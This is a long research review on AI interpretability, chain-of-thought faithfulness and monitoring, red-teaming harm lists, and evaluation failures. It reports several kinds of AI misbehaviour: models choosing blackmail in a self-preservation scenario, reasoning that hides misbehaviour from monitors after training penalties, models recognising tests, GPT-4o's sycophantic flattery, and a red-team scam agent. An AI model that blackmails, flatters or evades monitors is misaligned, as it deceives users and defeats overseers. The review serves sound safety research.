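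- **10 parameters, lists of two numbers.** ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists. The explanation cost about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimisation.
- **32 parameters, lists of three.** The model is right 98.5% of the time. By exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights, ARC roughly matched sampling, and it thinks it "more-or-less" understands the model.
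- **432 parameters, lists of ten.** The model is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC couldn't produce an adequate estimate.

The largest of the three models has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a set that leaves one number out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in the handmade model. A paper that covered only the five clear neurons and the handmade model would seem to have solved the problem.

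Readers of ARC's post have since made some progress. One commenter fitted the activity of four neurons well with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. ARC had already described three of those four. Martin Keane found that removing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, so the unnamed neurons also contribute to it. Keane also showed that each step is linear once the pattern of active neurons is known, so the remaining steps can be multiplied into one matrix. This gives the network's final state, but not yet the accuracy estimate ARC asked for.

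*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats sampling on wide, untrained networks by calculating how their random weights transform the distribution of inputs. The method doesn't need to name any part of the network, and ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its own approach. Trained networks are probably harder, because training creates structure that random weights lack. If such methods ever work on large trained models, people could account for the unnamed parts without making them legible.

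### Whether people can describe the features that matter

Most of these measurements don't show how many of the important features a person could name. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this with people, using six image models. Two had learned from labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which train on broad data for many later uses. The researchers chose features by importance rather than by label, taking the three SAE features that contributed most to the model's classification of each of 559 images.

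Participants saw the images that activated a feature most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and others described the feature in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, the larger labelled-image model scored 86. The four foundation models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Participants' descriptions of their features also fitted the images less well and agreed less with one another.

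People judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a foundation model that came last on the clicking task and had the lowest agreement between descriptions. A researcher who keeps the features that feel clear could therefore get wrong labels as well as an unrepresentative sample.

Colin and colleagues studied only six models, too few to establish their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to count as significant, and the estimates for classification and for dividing images into regions ran from −0.48 to −0.77. More capable models might well have less legible features. The models trained on labelled images may also have had an advantage, since they had learned to sort images into categories that people invented.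 Features with more concentrated activity were more interpretable, because people find it easier to describe something that appears in one spot.

The researchers selected features by importance, but they also excluded every feature active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed between 7 and 90 candidates per model. They cite the paper on dense latents for this rule, although its main finding was that such latents serve a function in the model. Widely active features are hard to name and would probably have been hard to locate too, so leaving them out may have raised all six models' scores.

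### What a harmless remainder would look like

The computation that named features leave out could be large and still harmless if it did nothing that people care about. To test this, researchers would replace everything they can't name, including the reconstruction error and the unlabelled latents, with values from unrelated texts. They would then check whether the model still refuses the same requests, tells the truth as often and gives the same answers.

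Average loss is too blunt for this purpose, so they would have to count changes in behaviour, and they would need a great many prompts. If none of $N$ randomly chosen prompts shows a change, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{N}$$

With 300,000 prompts, that is 1 in 100,000. A model that answers a billion similar prompts could behave differently on as many as 10,000 of them. The test would therefore also need unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks, and a deliberate search for the most damaging replacement. The search could use only values that the remainder takes on real text, to answer the objection about random interference.

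Current tools would fail. In one case, the scrambled malware request, the source of the refusal is hidden in the remainder. In Google DeepMind's test of harmful requests, a probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given an SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activity, so the reconstruction error contained useful information about harm. Bushnaq's team also found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal ruined the output, though their search wasn't limited to values from real text.

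Some failures would be too rare to find by testing any practical number of prompts. Researchers would need to calculate the chance of these failures from the weights, which is one of the uses ARC has in mind for its estimates. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the 432-parameter model.

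## Does readable reasoning show what drives a model's answer?

A model writes its chain of thought in ordinary language before giving its answer, so a line such as "let me check that again" needs no label, unlike an SAE latent. This makes it easy to treat the text as an explanation of the answer. Barez and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. Researchers can test whether the text shows what caused the answer by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, much as they test a latent by ablating it.

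### Deleting, paraphrasing and replacing the text

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, alter a whole chain of thought in three ways. They delete it and tell the model to answer without thinking. They have another model paraphrase it, keeping its meaning and approximate length. Or they replace it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task, such as working out a date when the question is about a string of zeros and ones. Each time, they measure the probability of the model's original answer. If that probability was $p$ before the change and $p'$ after it, the score for deletion or replacement is

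$$\frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}$$

The score is 0 if nothing changes and approaches 1 as the original answer becomes impossible. The sign is reversed for paraphrasing, so a negative score means the new wording made the original answer less likely. A fall in that answer's probability from 90% to 10% scores 0.91, but a fall from 99.9% to 99% scores 0.82, so a high score doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour.

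The pattern of results suggests what the text contributes:

| Role of the reasoning | Deleted | Paraphrased | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses its meaning | Probability falls | Little change | Probability falls |
| The model had already settled on its answer | Little change | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |
| The model depends on the exact wording | Probability falls | Probability falls | Probability falls |
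| The model needs some text there, whatever its content | Probability falls | Little change | Little change |

Liu and colleagues checked the tests on copies of a small model, each trained to have one fault. On three puzzle tasks, each test identified the fault it was meant for, though the paraphrasing signal sometimes faded later in training. The tests share a weakness with ablation. A model that always reasons before answering may do badly without its reasoning, or after irrelevant reasoning, simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

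### Steps with almost no effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of single steps in models with up to about a trillion parameters. They changed the numbers in one step by up to three, stopped the model there, and asked for its result. Then they did the same after also altering the numbers in all the earlier steps, because an intact earlier step might otherwise supply the same information, just as a backup attention head can hide the effect of an ablation. The True-Thinking Score averages the two changes in the model's confidence in its original answer:

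$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{earlier steps intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{earlier steps altered}}|\big)$$

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives this range as 30% to 60%.

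Many of the decorative steps looked like careful work. Most were calculations, and some were checks of earlier results. In one check, Nemotron3-Nano verified a trigonometric simplification. When the researchers corrupted that step, the model's confidence in its answer changed by less than one part in 100 billion.

They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning and asked it to answer again. It kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly made it worse. This is better evidence than the single scores, because many small effects could have added up to a large one. When they trained a smaller model on reasoning shortened in this way, its average length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a third.)

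A low score doesn't prove that a model ignored a step, because the model might have corrected a wrong number in it. MATH is also fairly easy for these models, and a model that can nearly answer without reasoning has little need for its steps. The newest commercial models might use more of what they write, but outsiders can't check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

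### Whether a reader can spot the steps that matter

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model working on a geometry problem wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

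To measure this, Du and colleagues let the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. If $V$ is the share of continuations that reach the original final answer, the step's effect is

$$A = V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

With only 50 continuations on each side, this difference can easily be off by ten percentage points by chance. The researchers therefore pooled neighbouring steps when $V$ stayed level between them. They counted a step as consequential only if they could be 95% sure that it changed $V$ by more than ten points. In a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, about 2% of steps qualified.

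They then asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to judge each step's effect from the text. The judges saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step. The larger ones beat random guessing, but the best scored only about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would allow. Training the same four models for this job helped, mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer:

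| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judges' score (random guessing: about 0.02) | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Rough ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the judges' top 0.5% of picks | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Even the judges' success on wrong answers may be partly superficial, because the step that states the final answer is often consequential in those responses, and a judge can learn to pick it out without following the reasoning. On right answers, the judges mostly failed to find the moment when the model worked out the solution. Larger trained judges did hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the problem is missing information in the text rather than the judges' lack of skill. But the study covered only maths problems and small models' reasoning, and it did not test human readers.

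An effect of zero also doesn't mean a step is useless. If the model would write some version of a calculation on every attempt, $V$ is the same before and after the calculation, even if the answer depends on it. Zhao and colleagues' method could give the same step a high score, because it corrupts the calculation instead of letting the model redo it.

### Sentences that report a motive

Safety researchers care more about sentences that reveal a bad motive than about geometry. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines four reasoning models in a scenario where they could blackmail someone. A reader would be most likely to quote the sentences in which a model expresses a wish to preserve itself. Because the model may bring the idea up again after such a sentence is deleted, the researchers resampled the reasoning until the idea stopped coming back, which took one to four rounds. Removing the idea made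 almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

The paper concludes that the decision came from noticing leverage and making a plan, not from explicit self-preservation. In this case, the most quotable sentences were a poor guide to which part of the text mattered. But a sentence can report a cause without being one, just as a thermometer shows a room's temperature without controlling it. If something like a wish to survive both affected the model's decision and led it to write the sentence, removing the sentence might change nothing even though the sentence was a true warning.

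The same distinction matters for a common test of honesty. Researchers add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model admits to using it. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert who sided with the author, only 15% did. In one example, the model cited the expert, which would count as honest in the usual test, but its steps had almost no effect because the hint had settled the answer from the start. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't show that its stated reasoning was false. A model's internal computation may not fit into a step-by-step account, so any account will leave things out.

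### Text that nobody can read

If unreadable text helps a model reach its answers, a monitor that relies on wording will miss part of the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade how legible the reasoning of 14 models was. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave clear final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning, and harder questions also reduced legibility.

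Jose also cut off the reasoning at the point where it became illegible and had the model answer from the readable part. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the illegible text was useful, but the cut also removed everything that came after it, including any readable steps. A fairer comparison would cut off readable reasoning at the same point and measure how much accuracy falls.

A more serious problem is that the R1 results depended on which company hosted the model. When the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, and its share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where the original text had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The first host had probably set the model up badly, in which case the bad setup caused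 much of the gibberish. Jose agreed that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but thought the QwQ results might depend less on the host. Jose also pointed out that strange text could help a model even if clearer text would help it more.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another failed attempt to reproduce the R1 results and questions the grading. Different grading models gave different scores when given the same instructions. Scores also got worse when a model switched languages coherently or was merely confused, although a monitor could have followed the text in both cases. Evaluators have found stranger fragments, such as "parted disclaim marinade", in the reasoning of OpenAI models, but OpenAI keeps that reasoning private, so outside researchers can't run deletion tests on it.

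Some odd text may be ordinary shorthand. One blogger gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the model went on, it dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the names. These abbreviations didn't save tokens, although they could look like the start of an efficient private language. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a 92-token passage of shorthand would have taken 89 tokens with the words written out. In another case, a model's occasional Chinese contained the kind of mistake people make when typing quickly on a phonetic keyboard. The blogger concluded that the models were imitating people's hurried notes.

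A critic replied that the worry is about familiar words drifting from their usual meanings, and that few people expect a whole new language. Such drift seems to have happened in OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning on hard science questions used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. Shorthand explains the DeepSeek examples well, but not o3's use of "overshadow". Drift could also be harder for a monitor to deal with than gibberish, because a sentence whose words have changed meaning can still look readable.

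### What monitors catch in practice

Monitoring can be useful even without understanding every step of a model's reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought (CoT) as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, not as a full account of its thinking. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR reports experiments suggesting that the text might still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

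Liu and colleagues recount that OpenAI researchers found a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions. A model that plans to cheat on a task may write the plan down, and one such sentence is enough to alert the monitor, even among hundreds of steps that don't affect the answer. But when developers penalised reasoning about misbehaviour during training, the reasoning began to look harmless while the misbehaviour continued. Selecting for reasoning that reads well can therefore make it a less reliable guide to what the model does.

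Monitors also seem to work better when the reasoning affects the result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did worse when an inserted cue mainly changed the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the reasoning. Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems nearly always had a consequential step, while responses to easier problems often had none. Monitoring therefore looks more promising for dangerous tasks that a model can't do without writing out its plan than for harmful choices that need no written reasoning, such as a biased recommendation.

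### Weighting steps by effect or by wording

Suppose a monitor scores the wording of each reasoning step for suspicion, $b$, from 0 to 1, and researchers measure the step's effect on the answer, $e$. They could raise an alarm when either the largest $b$ or the largest product $b \times e$ is high. A sentence about survival with $b = 0.9$ and $e = 0.001$ would trigger the first alarm but not the second. A plainly worded plan with $b = 0.5$ and $e = 0.4$ might trigger only the second.

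To choose between the two monitors, researchers would need transcripts from tasks where independent logs show whether the model misbehaved. These should include transcripts in which the model behaved well but wrote alarming sentences. The researchers would set both monitors to the same rate of false alarms and count how much misbehaviour each caught. They would also run a third monitor, with the measured effects shuffled at random among the steps, to check that any gain came from giving more weight to the right steps.

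Researchers should also test whether sentences that can be deleted with little effect on a model's answer predict what the model does elsewhere. If models that write about survival in one scenario misbehave more often in others, those sentences are informative and monitors should keep counting them. If the sentences predict nothing, monitors could safely give them less weight.

The compute needed to measure each step's effect limits how far monitors could rely on such measurements. A small model can take about 300 reasoning steps on a hard maths problem, so sampling 50 continuations per step would mean generating 15,000 for one response. A monitor might therefore have to measure only some passages, chosen because their wording looks suspicious. It would also need to include a sample of dull or garbled passages to catch harmful steps that don't look suspicious.

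## Do lists of known harms decide which failures testers find?

Just as a monitor can miss harmful reasoning that doesn't look suspicious, people who test a whole model before its release can miss harms that nobody has named. They usually work from a list of named harms, such as hate speech, fraud or help with weapons. The list makes the work manageable but limits what they can find.

### From a list of harms to a score

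Red-teamers try to make a model fail, while a safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that testers can run on any model. In both cases, testers normally start with a list of harms, write or borrow prompts for each one, and use a rule to classify responses as harmful or not. They then report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced a response classified as harmful.

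Testers can miss a failure at each of these steps. If flattery isn't on the list, nobody writes prompts for it. If fraud is on the list but every prompt is a single message in English, testers won't notice if a model helps fraudsters who write in Yoruba or who send twenty friendly messages first. And if the rule only checks for refusal phrases, a response that apologises and then gives the instructions counts as safe.

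Roughly, the testers find this share of a model's failures:

$$\text{share found} = c \times s \times r$$

Here $c$ is the share of failures that the list covers, $s$ is the share of covered failures that the prompts trigger, and $r$ is the share of triggered failures that the rule recognises. With values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, testers find 24% of all failures. Even a perfect search would find only 48%. Testers can improve $s$ with better attacks and more computing power, but they cannot estimate $c$ from the attack success rate.

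Most researchers take their lists from earlier work. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and found that 53 reused an existing list of harms and only four proposed a new one. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Reusing a list makes results easier to compare, but it also carries any gaps in the list into later papers.

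Wan and colleagues also ran eight scoring methods on identical responses from two Llama models. One researcher had labelled 1,040 of these responses by hand and judged 4.2% of one model's and 5.0% of the other's to be harmful. The eight methods gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful responses it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. It also flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. The labels come from one person, so they aren't a perfect standard. All eight methods agreed on 89% of the responses, so the choice of method matters most for borderline cases and small differences between models.

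Even a good rule usually judges only the text. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming exercises end once harmful content appears, without measuring what anyone could do with it. They would give people a safe stand-in for a dangerous task and calculate

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance with ordinary tools such as web search}}$$

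If 10% of people succeed with a search engine and 12% with the model, $U$ is 1.2. If 50% succeed with a different model, $U$ is 5. A rule based only on the text could give both models the same score.

### The same requests in six languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested what an English benchmark can miss. Gaikwad gave 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to Llama 3.1 8B, first in English and then machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model labelled each response safe or unsafe.

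| Type of request | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 50 | 11 of 250 (4%) |
| With background text | 0 of 25 | 24 of 125 (19%) |
| Total | 0 of 75 | 35 of 375 (9%) |

Someone who ran only the English version would have reported a perfect score. Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tries if the true rates were equal. This calculation overstates the certainty, because the 375 prompts are five translations of the same 75 requests. Seven requests that failed in all five languages would account for all 35 unsafe responses. No native speaker checked the labels. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof.

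Microsoft's red team had a more encouraging result with the company's Phi-3.5 models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Both results could be right, since those languages have far more text online than Yoruba or Swahili. The Microsoft team says that languages with less text need further study.

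Gaikwad's larger claim is that automated testers can't discover harms missing from their list, because finding them takes someone who knows the place where they occur. The experiment supports only part of this. It used the same list of harms in every language, so it found missing prompts rather than missing harms. Once Gaikwad had decided to add languages, the rest of the work took about two hours with a translation program and a laptop. A benchmark that Gaikwad cites, with queries written by 155 African experts, provides better evidence. Its makers found that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

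Testers in other fields have also missed failures outside what they chose to check. In 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it exploited faulty installation, faulty software and human procedures, although cryptographers had spent years checking the mathematics of such systems. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Other researchers had documented the effect in 2005 without prompting a fix, so finding a gap in a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will close it.

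### What researchers and companies put on their lists

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, from 257 papers. They sorted them by eleven principles:

| Principle | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14% |
| Trust | 84 | 11% |
| Seven others combined, including dignity, autonomy and responsibility | 79 | 10% |

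(A few measures count under more than one principle.) The measures also covered a narrow range of hazards. Fairness measures mostly compare outcomes, errors or performance between groups, and privacy measures mostly test whether an attacker could identify someone or extract their data. Rismani and colleagues found no measures for violence that technology makes easier, or for cultural, socio-economic and political harm.

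Fairness between groups is easier to express as a ratio than dignity is, which is consistent with legibility bias. But researchers may have studied fairness because unfair systems were doing a lot of damage. The review can't separate these explanations, because it found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a single component, such as a model or dataset, to a harm that users experienced. Its database search ended in August 2023, before most of today's tests of chatbots and agents. Rismani and colleagues were also working from a list themselves, since they sorted everything by eleven principles and five types of harm.

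Companies have shorter lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Nine of the companies track two to four areas of risk, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. All twelve scored between 0 and 10% on open-ended search for unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process meant to discover them.

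Some of the companies' reasons for leaving out risks concern legibility directly. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it is measurable and meets their other criteria. Cohere leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because studies of it often lack clear theories and mature methods. Requiring measurability is understandable, since a company can't set a numerical threshold for something it can't measure, but the requirement excludes some risks because researchers understand them poorly, whether or not they are dangerous.

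Other omissions come from dividing the work between groups. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities in order to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. It dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. This division works as long as some group covers what the others leave out.

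### Testers who define new harms

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on what they promise in writing, but some companies do more than they promise. Microsoft is one of the twelve, and its red team describes defining new categories of harm as part of its work. Drawing on more than 80 operations between 2021 and 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, imagine the damage that could result, and work backwards to possible causes.

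For example, the team noticed that newer models might be more persuasive than older chatbots and wondered how criminals could exploit that. The testers got a model to accept the goal of scamming someone, told it about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs. The resulting system could hold a natural conversation with a victim. A benchmark that scored single written answers would not have revealed the danger of this combination.

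The team also played the part of users in distress, such as someone grieving or thinking about self-harm. These users aren't trying to make the model fail, whereas most safety research assumes an attacker. At first the team had no settled rule for which responses were acceptable, so it started writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

These cases are good evidence that testers can look beyond a list when that is their job, but weaker evidence of how well it works. The account comes from the company itself and doesn't include counts of the new harms the team found or missed. Fraud and self-harm were also familiar problems, so the team had found new forms of known harms. Once testers describe a new harm, others can build a benchmark for it.

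### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A harm can also have a name and still go untested. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released.

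The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and personality, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't told them to look for sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it.

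OpenAI weighed a few people's impressions against favourable numbers and decided to launch, which it describes as "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. But the company had no test result for sycophancy to weigh against its other results. The trial with users was also worse than no test, because people who enjoy flattery may rate it highly, so sycophancy can raise the score. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

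That is easy to see afterwards. The newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one, and that relying on impressions feels risky. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out fine. Suppose they object to 20 of every 100 updates, and that five of the 100 are faulty, including four they objected to. A company that always listened to them would stop four of the five faulty updates but also hold back 16 good ones. That might still be worthwhile if a delay does little harm and a bad update reaches hundreds of millions of people.

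OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would let testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics look good, and it planned to let volunteers try some models early. The last two measures are more relevant to faults that nobody has a test for.

### Failures without a theme

The GPT-4o fault was easy to describe once people knew what to look for, because the model kept erring in the same direction. Other failures differ from one attempt to the next, so no category fits them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures how much of models' error varies in this way.

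Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. Let $y$ be the correct answer, $f$ the model's answer on one attempt, and $\bar f$ its average answer, all written as lists of probabilities over the options. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-y\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|\bar f-y\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

A model's error can be split into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. If the correct answer is A and a model always picks B, its error-incoherence is 0%. If it picks A half the time and otherwise picks B, C or D equally often, the total error is 1, the squared bias is 1/3 and the variance is 2/3, so its error-incoherence is 67%. The paper's main results for multiple-choice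 questions use a related formula based on KL divergence, but the squared-error version shown here gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more inconsistent, although about as accurate, so the rise wasn't only because harder questions need more reasoning. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time the researchers asked it about being disconnected.

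Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter result was quite noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably.

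Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Critics thought this went much too far. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, gives the share of error that comes from variance and not the size of the error. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.04. Its error-incoherence rises from 25% to 80%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. A highly capable system could therefore be "incoherent" in this sense and still be very good at achieving its goals.

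RobertM also argues that the paper assumes that models don't scheme. One of the paper's authors replied that a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But a schemer that behaved well in tests would add nothing to the measured bias, and models can often recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 has shown.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers a different explanation for the results on reasoning length. A short argument may justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can make almost any of them sound plausible. The extra variance would then come from the questions rather than the models. The correlation would still be real, and testers could still expect less consistent errors on long tasks, but the correlation would be weak evidence about how models form goals.

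In replies to RobertM, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. They revised their blog post but maintained that the link with task length was extremely robust. An important limit, stated in the paper, is that they believe the training goal in their tasks closely matched the intended one. They expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. That is roughly what happened with GPT-4o, which learned to please people partly because OpenAI had rewarded it for winning their approval.

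The results are therefore a poor reason to worry less about coherent bad goals, but a better reason to change how testers work. Suppose an agent ruins a task in one run out of 100, in a different way each time. A benchmark that runs the task once has a 1% chance of catching this. Thirty runs have a 26% chance, and 300 runs have a 95% chance. Testers also need a rule that recognises damage of any kind, such as a check for changes to files the agent had no reason to touch.

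The researchers confirmed with o4-mini that averaging many answers reduces variance. In the multiple-choice example above, averaging ten answers at a time would cut error-incoherence from 67% to 17%. But an agent can't average ten attempts when the first one may be irreversible, such as deleting a database.

### What named categories are good for

Testing against a fixed list of known harms, with the same prompts and scoring rule each time, lets a developer tell whether this month's model is safer than last month's and lets an outsider check the claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who spend much of their time looking beyond existing lists, agree that benchmarks make models easy to compare and take much less human effort. Even Gaikwad accepts that automated testers search a fixed list faster and more cheaply than people do. Most users are probably better off if developers reliably prevent twenty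 known harms than if they look for new ones and forget to recheck the old.

When harms are named, outsiders can also hold companies to their commitments. Under a California law, SB-53, the largest AI developers must publish their safety frameworks and can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It would be hard to fine a company for failing to look for a harm that no one had named. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies already make their commitments difficult to check by saying only that they "may" take important steps. When xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety document, critics could object because the company had promised in writing to share its test results.

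But a company can also make specific promises about open-ended search. It could promise to spend a set number of hours testing without a list, publish any new categories the testers propose, and explain which ones it added to its tests and why. According to Stelling and colleagues, ten of the twelve companies currently give no clear process for updating their plans when they discover a new risk. Gaikwad suggests scoring testers separately on how well they search a list and how quickly they add to it, and publishing with each benchmark a list of the languages, countries and uses it leaves out.

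### Comparing test results with later incidents

To test whether lists narrow what testers find, researchers could take the test reports that companies wrote before releasing their models, wait a year or two, and sort the serious incidents that followed by whether they were on the list. People who hadn't seen the test results should do the sorting.

The share of incidents that weren't on the list would not answer the question, however. Developers fix many listed problems before release, so most of the remaining incidents could be unlisted even if the list were very good. A fairer study would assign two teams to each of several dozen products. One team would work from a standard list, and the other would get only a description of the product and its users. The teams would have equal skills, hours and tools, and would submit sealed reports of the failures they found and those they expected.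 Independent judges would later count how many incidents each team had anticipated, weighted by harm. They would also need to count problems that developers fixed because of a report, since leaving these out would penalize the team that found them.

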